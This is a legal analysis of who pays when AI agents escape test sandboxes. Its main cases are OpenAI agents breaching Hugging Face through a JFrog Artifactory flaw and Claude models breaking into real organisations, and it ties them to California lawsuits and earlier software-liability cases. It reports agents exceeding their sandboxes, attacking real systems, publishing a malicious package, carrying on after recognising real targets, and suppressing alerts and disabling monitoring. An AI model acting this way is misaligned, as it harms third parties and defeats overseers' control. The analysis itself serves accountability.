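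The purpose of the test weakens the zero-day argument further. OpenAI was measuring whether its models could find and exploit vulnerabilities, and Artifactory was one of the few pieces of outside software the models could reach. A company running such a test has more reason than most to expect a zero-day in the software surrounding the test.

OpenAI may also have known about weaknesses in Artifactory before May. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI researchers are credited with discovering at least three of the vulnerabilities published on 27 July. One of them allowed the server to make unauthorised requests. JFrog lists it as affecting only versions before 7.133.6, and had released version 7.146.7 by 16 April. The researchers may have reported the flaw before the incident or found it later in an outdated copy, perhaps one that OpenAI was still running. Either possibility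 could help a claimant, but neither company has confirmed that the agents used this flaw.

A claimant would find it harder to show that OpenAI should have expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated research had used exposed credentials to set up a small application on Hugging Face's platform, but OpenAI does not indicate that anyone noticed at the time. The claimant probably doesn't need to prove this point, because an agent that escapes from a hacking test is a danger to anyone who runs a website, including Hugging Face.

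OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. A fair court would allow for that hindsight. The agent that left a file on 8 May was working on a spreadsheet, and one odd file is easy to miss. The evidence of foreseeability becomes reasonably good on 27 June and strong on 5 July. The decision to resume testing on 7 July looks the hardest to defend, because OpenAI could have waited until it could run the tests without Artifactory. The California lawsuits that followed will probably have to address these dates.

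### Three incidents without a supplier's flaw

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results of a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The tests involved environments run by Irregular, a company that helps AI labs test their models. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

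In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude ended up in the real company's systems, where it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows. It carried on even after recognising that the target was real. In the second, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further into the company's systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

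Anthropic stresses that its models used an open path, while OpenAI's exploited an unknown vulnerability, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That distinction may be reassuring about the models, but it is unhelpful to Anthropic on liability because the company cannot point to a zero-day in a supplier's software. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is a basic precaution, and Anthropic accepts that careful checks like this could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The models' apparent belief that they were in a simulation would not be much of a defence either, since a negligence claim concerns the care the companies took.

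Irregular would be the obvious party to share the cost. Its contract and correspondence with Anthropic might show which of them had agreed to close the connection. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement is about engineering and would probably not prevent it from seeking a contribution from Irregular.

The victims might never have made a claim. The earliest incidents date from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything until Anthropic reviewed its records and told them. A rule that punished this kind of review too heavily would discourage other labs from checking their own records.

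The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". Anthropic discovered its incidents only on 24 July, so they cannot show what OpenAI should have expected at the start of that month. OpenAI could cite them as evidence that its precautions were no worse than those of a leading competitor, but US courts treat common practice as relevant, not decisive. Any lab that has a similar accident after July 2026 will find it much harder to argue that the accident was unforeseeable.

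### Tests rather than sales

When the agents escaped, OpenAI was running an internal test, mainly on a research model it never intended to release, and was not supplying a product to a customer. This matters because strict liability applies mostly to those who sell or otherwise distribute products. A claimant might point out that GPT-5.6 Sol is on the market, but the agents in the test ran with different settings and fewer safeguards than the commercial version, and the research model did most of the damage.

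Hugging Face would therefore probably have to rely on negligence, which does not require a sale or intent to harm. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believes there was "no malicious intent". That statement would matter more in a criminal prosecution than in a negligence case.

The lack of a sale also has some disadvantages for OpenAI. OpenAI made the model, chose the settings and ran the test, so it had no customer to share the blame and no sales contract to cap what it owed. It could argue that testing dangerous abilities before release benefits the public, and a court might give that some weight in deciding how much care was reasonable. But the same argument supports spending more on containment, since OpenAI ran these tests to find out what the models could do.

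JFrog, by contrast, does distribute Artifactory commercially. If a court treated the server as a product, a claimant could in principle bring a strict liability claim against JFrog without proving carelessness, but would have to prove carelessness against OpenAI. That would be a strange result, because OpenAI had several weeks of warnings and JFrog, as far as the published record shows, heard about the problem only on 6 July.

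## The California lawsuits against OpenAI

Two lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face are before the San Francisco Superior Court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the first on 29 September 2026. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed the second on 16 November. Both are suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls. Neither Hugging Face nor JFrog, whose package server the agents exploited, is a party to either suit. On 12 November, four other nonprofits filed a broader case in the same court, seeking to halt advanced AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). JFrog is not a defendant in that case either.

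### A nonprofit's hacking claim

California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, makes it a crime to knowingly access other people's computers without permission, or to cause such access. Victims can also sue under it, but only if they own or lease the computers or data involved. LASST does not, so it is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A violation of almost any other law can count as an unlawful practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 by causing the access to Hugging Face's systems, by taking or using data, and by introducing a "computer contaminant" (roughly, malicious code).

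A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. LASST alleges that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that such costs can be enough if an organisation incurs them to protect an existing mission and not to prepare for the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably argue that a legal nonprofit's briefings about an incident are hard to separate from its lawsuit over it.

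LASST wants injunctions and legal fees, not damages. One proposed injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers, including through its agents. This might achieve little, because OpenAI could say it would not have violated such an order in July, when nobody there knew about the break-in. LASST also wants an order against unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. That order could do more to change how OpenAI runs its tests, but a judge may find it too vague to enforce.

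LASST also argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by making others bear the harm from its unsafe decisions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This argument could still succeed if the hacking claim under section 502 fails, because a business practice can be unfair without being a crime. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

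### The state's suit

Bonta does not need to show an injury of his own, because the Unfair Competition Law authorises the Attorney General to sue on the public's behalf. His suit appears to be the first by a US state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), although other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models without adequate containment or monitoring even though it knew they were dangerous, and that it misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and close oversight. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state relies partly on the Preparedness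 Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, which called for continuous monitoring.

The flaw in JFrog's package server does not rebut the accusation of deception. If OpenAI told the public that it watched its tests closely when it did not, the statement was misleading regardless of the flaw.

The state further alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) reports that the suit claims OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents. The alleged totals do not show how serious each incident was or how many happened before July. Only earlier incidents could have warned OpenAI about what happened to Hugging Face, though later ones could support an injunction by showing that the problem continues.

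More detail may emerge if the case proceeds. Bonta's office had already been investigating for weeks when it issued its press release *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and the office alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with public material and redacted messages. Now that the state has sued, it can also demand documents from OpenAI through ordinary court procedure.

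The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But the accusation of deception could produce far more violations, and so larger penalties than the attack itself, because California courts can count misleading communications separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties calculated this way against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

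Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Those profits could be hard to calculate because the attack came from an internal test.

Bonta's other legal basis is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets governments stop activities that harm a community. The state must show that OpenAI's testing substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right that many people share. OpenAI can reply that its agents attacked one company rather than the public. But the Attorney General's Office lists other alleged targets, including informational websites and foreign government databases of health information, and argues that any computer connected to the internet could be at risk.

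The most useful California precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to remove lead paint from older houses. That paint was already on the walls, but much of the danger Bonta describes lies in future tests. The court also required proof that the companies had promoted the paint despite knowing it was hazardous. A similar requirement would protect JFrog much better than OpenAI, because JFrog apparently did not know about its flaws, while OpenAI knew a good deal about what its models could do.

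Pusateri replied that the state is singling out OpenAI "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That is not a complete defence, and it may even help Bonta, because it is hard to argue that a risk was unforeseeable when every major lab has identified it. OpenAI would presumably answer that the labs learned much of what they know about the risk after July.

Pusateri also points to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. These are relevant to an injunction because a judge may see no need to order changes that a company has already made. Bonta's best response is OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

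### What Assembly Bill 316 rules out

Since 1 January 2026, California has restricted an obvious defence for OpenAI, that its agents acted independently. Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It therefore covers an AI lab, a vendor that adapts the lab's model and a business that uses the resulting agent. Without such a rule, all of them could blame the software, which cannot pay damages.

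The section does not affect other defences, so a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies. OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that the agents acted on their own, but it can use comparative fault to argue that JFrog supplied a server with a dangerous flaw and should bear part of the responsibility.

The forbidden argument will sometimes be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. "Nobody could have predicted that the agents would do this" is a permitted argument about foreseeability, but it relies on the same facts as the forbidden argument that "the agents did it by themselves". A judge could ask whether the evidence concerns OpenAI's precautions or only the agents' independence. Evidence that OpenAI had blocked the known flaw before it resumed testing would pass that test.

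The section's wording also creates a problem for LASST, because it concerns AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. LASST would have to argue that the AI also harmed it by causing it to lose staff hours. Hugging Face would not have this problem if it sued.

### Whether JFrog's flaw breaks the chain

OpenAI might argue that the flaw in the package server, not its own decisions, caused the attack. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and several parties' conduct can meet that test. The escape on 8 July required both the flaw and OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests, so that decision is still a cause.

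A careless defendant can still escape liability if the harm resulted from a superseding cause, a later, independent event so extraordinary that it would be unfair to hold the defendant responsible for the result. JFrog's flaw is unlikely to qualify because it was already in the server when OpenAI resumed testing. The agents found and used the flaw later, but OpenAI would struggle to call that independent, since it was running the agents to test exactly that skill.

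Bonta's lawyers seem to have prepared for this argument, because they describe the testing environment as "flawed and exploitable". They treat the weak server as part of what OpenAI did wrong, regardless of who wrote the code. LASST similarly emphasises how soon OpenAI resumed the tests after shutting the server down.

OpenAI's best argument is that the flaw behind the 8 July escape was a zero-day vulnerability. That might limit how much blame a court assigns to OpenAI, but it probably would not break the chain of causation. The argument would be much stronger for an ordinary business whose agent went wrong while filling in spreadsheets.

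### Whose knowledge counts

The word "knowingly" is probably the greatest obstacle for LASST's claim under section 502. No OpenAI employee is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and by OpenAI's account nobody there connected the attack to its tests until a week after it ended. (Bonta's lawyers write that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's published timeline has OpenAI informing Hugging Face.)

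Some of the agents appeared to understand what they were doing. LASST cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Courts count an employee's knowledge as the employer's, but they developed that rule for people. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. Attributing an AI agent's knowledge to OpenAI would therefore be a considerable step for a court.

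Assembly Bill 316 removes a defence, but LASST still has to prove knowledge as part of its own case. LASST could respond that "we did not know what our agents were doing" is the autonomy defence in different words. A court would probably disagree, because otherwise almost any unauthorised access by an AI would count as a knowing act by its developer.

LASST therefore also needs to show what people at OpenAI knew. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness generally means believing that something is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. An employee who misses an alert, or investigates it and underestimates the danger, does not meet that standard. On the published facts, the staff who let the June run continue seem to have investigated and underestimated the danger, which looks more like negligence.

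The outcome may depend on what section 502 requires a person to know. If it requires knowledge that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, the claim almost certainly fails. If it requires only knowledge that a test is likely to send agents into somebody's computers without permission, LASST has a better case, because of the warnings staff had received by 5 July. LASST also relies on OpenAI's choices to switch off safeguards against hacking and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. However, courts tend to read criminal statutes such as section 502 narrowly when the wording is unclear. Knowing that there is a risk of unauthorised access is also not quite the same as knowing that it will happen.

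The claims could still succeed even though no human decided to attack Hugging Face. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, under the federal computer crime law, of a student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet. Morris had not picked each computer, and the prosecution did not have to prove that he intended the damage. But he had written the program to enter computers without permission, whereas OpenAI had given its agents tasks to complete inside a sandbox. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), another federal appeals court held a company liable under section 502 for continuing to access Facebook's data after Facebook had told it to stop. Nobody is known to have given OpenAI a comparable warning before the July attack.

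LASST's chances under section 502 therefore look modest unless internal records show that someone at OpenAI knew more than the company has disclosed. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. Even if LASST proves this, a court could find that OpenAI did not know the agents were breaking into other people's computers.

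The state's claims do not depend on this kind of knowledge. Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowing that its models were dangerous, and his lawyers point out that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If OpenAI knew little about what its agents were doing in July, that would help its defence against LASST but strengthen the state's accusation that it failed to monitor them.

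### Could OpenAI bring in JFrog?

In California, a defendant can bring another company into a case by filing a cross-complaint if the claim arises from the same events. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed a defendant to use this procedure to seek a share of the damages from someone the plaintiff had not sued. OpenAI could probably do the same to JFrog in an ordinary damages case, but it would have to show that JFrog was legally responsible for part of the harm.

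OpenAI would have very little to claim from JFrog in the present suits. LASST is seeking orders about OpenAI's future conduct, so there are no damages to divide. The civil penalties would punish OpenAI for its own violations, and a court would be unlikely to let it pass them on to a supplier. OpenAI might try to recover part of the cost of ending a public nuisance, but if that money goes to better monitoring and containment, JFrog could reply that OpenAI should have been paying for those already. OpenAI might also have a contractual claim, subject to any liability limits it accepted when it licensed the server.

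The state could in theory sue JFrog. The state's complaint names 100 unidentified defendants, or "Does", a common device in California that lets a plaintiff add parties later. However, Bonta's lawyers group these defendants with the two named companies under the label "OpenAI", and their accusations concern OpenAI's own decisions. The lawyers are more likely to use the device to add a related company or an individual than an outside supplier.

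If JFrog became a defendant, it could argue that OpenAI's agents acted autonomously, a defence that OpenAI lacks. Section 1714.46 denies that defence only to those who developed, modified or used the AI, and nothing published suggests that JFrog did any of these things with OpenAI's agents. JFrog could also argue that the maker of a package server should not have to anticipate hundreds of AI agents working together to break it. This seems fair to JFrog, which had no say in the tests, but a vendor may be unable to use an agent's autonomy as a defence against the victim and then face that same defence when it tries to recover some of the money from a supplier.

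OpenAI may also have tactical reasons to leave JFrog out. If OpenAI brought it in, JFrog would ask about the shared credential, the access settings and the decision to resume testing. JFrog's staff also know the server better than anyone else who might testify.

### A claim that Hugging Face could bring

Neither suit requires the court to decide how much Hugging Face lost, whether it should have protected itself better, or what share of the loss JFrog should bear. Even if LASST and the state won everything they are asking for, Hugging Face would receive no compensation.

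As the owner of the servers, Hugging Face could sue directly under section 502, which allows an owner to recover its losses, including the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or damaged anything. This would cover much of the forensic work. But Hugging Face would have the same difficulty as LASST in proving that OpenAI acted knowingly. A negligence claim would require proof only of carelessness, but it might not cover the forensic work.

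In a negligence case, OpenAI could also argue comparative fault and ask the jury to assign shares of the fault to JFrog for the flaw and to Hugging Face for its own weaknesses. Hugging Face's share would reduce the damages it could collect. OpenAI would generally still owe JFrog's share of the financial losses, because California keeps joint and several liability for such losses, and would have to recover that amount from JFrog.

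The existing suits could still help Hugging Face. California courts sometimes allow a new plaintiff to rely on findings against a defendant that fought and lost on the same issue in an earlier case. If the state proves at trial that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, Hugging Face might not have to prove it again. It could not use such findings against JFrog, which would have had no opportunity to contest them. A settlement would probably leave no findings to rely on, though documents made public during the suits could still be useful.

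LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. He said he saw "structural reasons" for this. One may be that OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face. Section 502 gives Hugging Face three years to sue from the attack or the discovery of the damage, whichever is later, so it can wait until at least July 2029 to see what the other plaintiffs uncover.

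## Earlier software failures that reached the courts

No US court appears to have ruled yet on who pays after an AI agent escapes. Judges will therefore look to older cases in which one company's software failed and another company's decisions added to the harm.

| Failure | Flaw | Decision that added to the harm | Who faced claims | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 | Known bug in Apache Struts, an open-source component | Equifax did not install the fix | Equifax | At least $575 million |
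| Capital One, 2019 | Misconfigured firewall on Amazon's cloud | Capital One let the firewall's account read customer data | Capital One and Amazon | $80 million penalty, $190 million settlement |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Zero-day in Progress Software's file transfer product | Users allegedly failed to safeguard the data they held | Progress, users of MOVEit and the users' clients | About $31 million in six settlements, none of them with Progress |
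| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update to a security program | Delta recovered slowly, according to CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike | Undecided; Delta claims about $500 million |

The sums are a poor guide to fault, because most of them come from settlements, in which companies usually admit nothing.

### Equifax and the missing patch

Equifax, a US credit reporting agency, ran its website for disputing credit reports on Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that relies largely on volunteers, maintains Struts. On 7 March 2017 the foundation published a fix for a critical bug. Equifax's security staff told colleagues to install the fix within 48 hours, but nobody installed it on the dispute website. Intruders got in on 13 May, stayed until late July and took data on about 147 million people.

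The bug gave the intruders access only to the dispute website. They reached dozens of unrelated databases because they found usernames and passwords that Equifax had stored unencrypted. Equifax had also let a security certificate expire, so a device meant to inspect the traffic had not done so for months. Like Equifax, the photo studio's vendor made the mistake of leaving a password where a bug could expose it.

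In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to settle with the Federal Trade Commission, a second federal regulator, most US states and the affected consumers. The Apache Software Foundation paid nothing, and the main lawsuits did not name it as a defendant. Like most open-source projects, it had disclaimed liability in its licence and had little money. It had also published the fix two months before the break-in.

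This was probably the right result, since Equifax could easily have prevented the breach and the foundation could not have installed the patch for it. But the case is a weaker guide to zero-days. If the intruders had struck in February, before the patch was released, Equifax could have defended its failure to patch, though not its handling of passwords. The foundation would very likely still have paid nothing. A vendor that builds an agent on Linux should expect the kernel developers to pay nothing either, whether or not a fix exists when the agent escapes.

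### Capital One and its cloud provider

Capital One, a US bank, kept its credit card applications on servers rented from Amazon. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, got through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured. The firewall's account could read stored customer data, a permission that a firewall does not need. According to the complaint in *Edmondson et al v. Capital One Financial Corporation et al*, the breach affected about 106 million people and the stolen data included approximately 140,000 Social Security numbers.

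After the Capital One cloud hack, Amazon said its cloud had worked as designed and Capital One had made the mistake. Consumers sued both companies. Mealey's (2020), a legal news service, reported that in September 2020 a federal judge in Virginia let claims for negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment go ahead, at least in part, against both. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) treats the ruling as notable mainly because Amazon had only an indirect relationship with the applicants.

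If Amazon's product had no bug, the plaintiffs had to explain what Amazon did wrong. According to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021), they argued that Amazon should have secured its networks and known about the threats to Capital One's data. In October 2019, two US senators had more specifically accused Amazon of not protecting its cloud against this type of attack when its competitors protected theirs. Amazon introduced an optional safeguard the next month.

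The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle the consumers' lawsuit. No jury divided the blame, so we don't know whether Amazon would have lost. But the case suggests that a supplier cannot count on early dismissal by blaming its customer's settings.

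JFrog might face a similar argument over its Anonymous Access setting. Its customers had to turn that risky setting on, so it would have a better answer than Amazon, which left customers to turn on the extra safeguard themselves.

### MOVEit: the supplier as a defendant

Companies use MOVEit, a program made by Progress Software, to send large files. A criminal group used a zero-day vulnerability in MOVEit to copy personal data from many customers' systems at once. Progress discovered the attack on the evening of 28 May 2023, according to its quarterly report to investors (Progress Software, 2026). The security firm Emsisoft later counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and over 90 million affected people.

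Unlike the Apache Software Foundation, Progress sells its software and had not published a fix before the attack. It became a central defendant in lawsuits that the federal courts combined before one judge in Massachusetts. In July 2025 the judge narrowed the litigation but let negligence and several other claims proceed against Progress and four groups of companies that had used MOVEit, according to Law360's *In re: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*.

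Progress has also had some success, with the court wholly or partly dismissing 23 of the 33 claims in the test cases by mid-2026. The court set a deadline of 29 September 2026 for gathering evidence and scheduled arguments into the fourth quarter on whether the victims can sue as a class. Progress did not expect the litigation to end before mid-2027, so nobody yet knows whether a supplier will have to pay for harm caused by a zero-day.

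In the meantime, organizations that used MOVEit have been paying settlements. Law360 gives amounts for six of them, ranging from $2.4 million from a Nebraska bank to $9.95 million from a company that handles student records. Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, about $12.50 each before deductions.

The judge found it "plausible" that the companies using MOVEit directly had breached their duty to take reasonable measures to protect the data, even though there was no fix they could have installed, according to Hagens Berman's *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), a summary by one of the plaintiffs' law firms. A company can, for instance, delete files after sending them. This is a problem for OpenAI, whose best argument is also that its agents used a zero-day. Under the reasoning in MOVEit,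 a zero-day is not enough to get a lawsuit against the company that ran the software dismissed at an early stage if the company's own precautions could have limited the damage.

The lawsuits also reach companies further from the flaw. In *MDL Order No. 34*, Judge Levenson (2026) describes defendants that had no contract with Progress and did not use MOVEit directly, but had given people's data to vendors. The plaintiffs asked the court to make these defendants disclose their own cybersecurity practices and any value they got from the data they shared. A business that gives its customers' records to an agent vendor would be in much the same position. Britain's financial regulator took a similar view of outsourcing in 2023, when it fined Equifax's UK subsidiary about £11.2 million for failing to oversee the security of data it had sent to its American parent.

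Progress may still have to pay some of the cost. One insurer is suing Progress to recover the money it spent on a customer's behalf, and one customer has filed a claim against Progress within the main litigation. But Progress may not be able to pay much. It had $103 million in cash at the end of May 2026, a little more than a dollar for each person affected, and $1.1 million left of its $15 million in cyber insurance. JFrog or any other supplier of a widely used component could have the same problem, because one flaw can harm all its customers in the same week.

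In October 2024 a federal court in California refused to dismiss a negligence claim against Accellion, which, like the maker of MOVEit, sold a file transfer product. Inside Class Actions' *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed* (2024) reports that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a duty of care towards consumers, even though these were customers of Accellion's customers. As in the MOVEit ruling, the court assumed that the allegations were true, so a claimant would still have to prove them.

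### CrowdStrike and the contract

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers an update that made the program look for a 21st item in a list of 20, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike that October in a Georgia state court.

CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta signed a contract with CrowdStrike in June 2022 that limits both companies' liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages. Most of an airline's outage costs could fall under that exclusion. CrowdStrike said in a statement to FOX 5 Atlanta (*Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*) that it was confident the contract would cap any remaining claims "in the single-digit-millions of dollars". Even $9 million would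 be less than 2% of the losses Delta claims.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta sue CrowdStrike for gross negligence, which is a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. Georgia courts generally do not let companies limit their liability for gross negligence by contract, so this claim could be worth far more than the others. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on one computer. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that the judge considered this allegation sufficient at this stage, together with a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". Delta may also sue for computer trespass over an alleged unauthorised back door into its systems.

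The press disagreed about who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says that Delta can pursue much of its lawsuit, whereas Transportation Today titled its report *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Both readings are defensible, because the value of the case depends mostly on whether Delta can recover more than the cap on its surviving claims. The suit appears to still be pending.

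CrowdStrike can also argue that Delta made its own losses worse. Fortune (2024) reported that the US Department of Transportation looked into why Delta took longer to recover than other airlines, and that Delta's chief executive said the airline depended more heavily on Windows. The department has since closed its investigation, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. A business that loses its files to an escaped agent can expect similar questions about its backups.

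Delta, one of the world's largest airlines, accepted these terms, and a photo studio buying an agent online would have almost no chance of negotiating better ones. The contract does not bind the owner's sister, who lost her photographs, but she has to overcome the first of three legal doctrines that would matter in nearly any American case about an escape.

### When the loss is only financial

The economic loss rule often prevents people from suing in negligence for a purely financial loss. When companies have a contract, the rule keeps their dispute within it, so that a disappointed customer cannot get around a liability cap by calling a broken promise negligence. The rule also prevents unlimited liability to strangers, because one accident can cost thousands of people money without injuring them or damaging their property.

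Delta faced the contractual version of the rule. Judge Ellerbe did not accept Delta's general arguments against it, and Transportation Today quotes her reasoning that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid it. The gross negligence claim survived because of an alleged "confidential relationship" between the two companies, which could create a duty outside the contract. FOX 5 Atlanta reports that the court described such relationships as rare.

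The *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) probably best illustrate how the economic loss rule applies between strangers. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, thousands of residents left their homes and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover this lost income in negligence. If an escaped agent took a platform like Hugging Face offline for a week, companies that depended on it would be in roughly the same position as those businesses.

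Data breach victims have sometimes done better. In January 2019, a federal judge let consumers sue Equifax for negligence, reasoning that the company had a duty to protect their data independent of any contract. Four months later, the Georgia Supreme Court held in *Department of Labor v. McConnell* that Georgia law recognises no general duty to safeguard personal information. Pennsylvania's highest court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a case about hospital employees' data. The choice of state can therefore decide a claim. According to an order in *In re: Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, Capital One asked the court to apply Virginia law to five of the consumers' claims, and Amazon joined the request.

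These cases do not fit an agent escape very well. Any duty Equifax owed arose because it had collected people's data and was supposed to look after it. OpenAI had never collected the private file that its agents took from a Hugging Face user. A claimant would have to argue that OpenAI created the danger by running the agents and so had a duty to contain them, much as someone who keeps a dangerous animal has to stop it from getting out. That is a more natural basis for a duty, but courts have mostly applied it to physical harm.

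Much may then depend on whether files count as property. If they do, the sister has suffered property damage and the economic loss rule does not bar her claim. Courts in two insurance cases disagreed on a similar question. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that losing the data and settings on a computer system could be physical damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so a judge in a negligence case could decide differently. It would be odd, though, for a vendor to owe the sister for a broken picture frame but not for the only copies of her photographs.

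### Whether the component or the assembly was defective

A manufacturer usually cannot avoid liability for its product by blaming a part it bought. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wheel that Buick had bought from another company collapsed on a new car. New York's highest court held that Buick still had a duty to inspect the wheel. If the law treats an agent product as a product, its vendor is in the same position as Buick.

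The wheel's maker has its own rules. The component parts doctrine appears in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which belongs to the same series as the *Restatement of Agency*. It makes a commercial supplier of a component liable for harm to people or property in two situations:

- The component was defective in itself, and that defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the larger product, the integration made that product defective, and this defect caused the harm.

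A supplier who sells a sound component and takes no part in designing the finished product is not liable for harm that product causes. New Jersey's highest court ruled this way in *Zaza v. Marquess and Nell* (1996). A company had made a metal tank to order for an industrial system, and a worker was burned because the finished system lacked safety devices. The company did not have to pay because it had not been responsible for adding them. Without this rule, every maker of screws or valves would need to study each customer's design.

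JFrog had no known part in designing OpenAI's tests, so a claimant would have to use the first route and show that the package server itself was defective. A flaw that lets users make the server connect to places it should not looks like such a defect, as would the Linux kernel bug in the Cowork case. But section 5 covers only those in the business of selling or distributing components. That would probably exclude volunteers, though not necessarily a company that sells its own version of Linux.

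Whether a supplier is strictly liable for a bug depends partly on how courts classify the defect. American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design itself is unsafe. A supplier is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was. Under the Restatement, liability for a design defect depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, a test close to negligence. Like a manufacturing defect, a bug is unintended, but like a design defect, it is in every copy of the program. Courts would probably treat most bugs as design defects, so a supplier could still argue about what reasonable engineering would have achieved.

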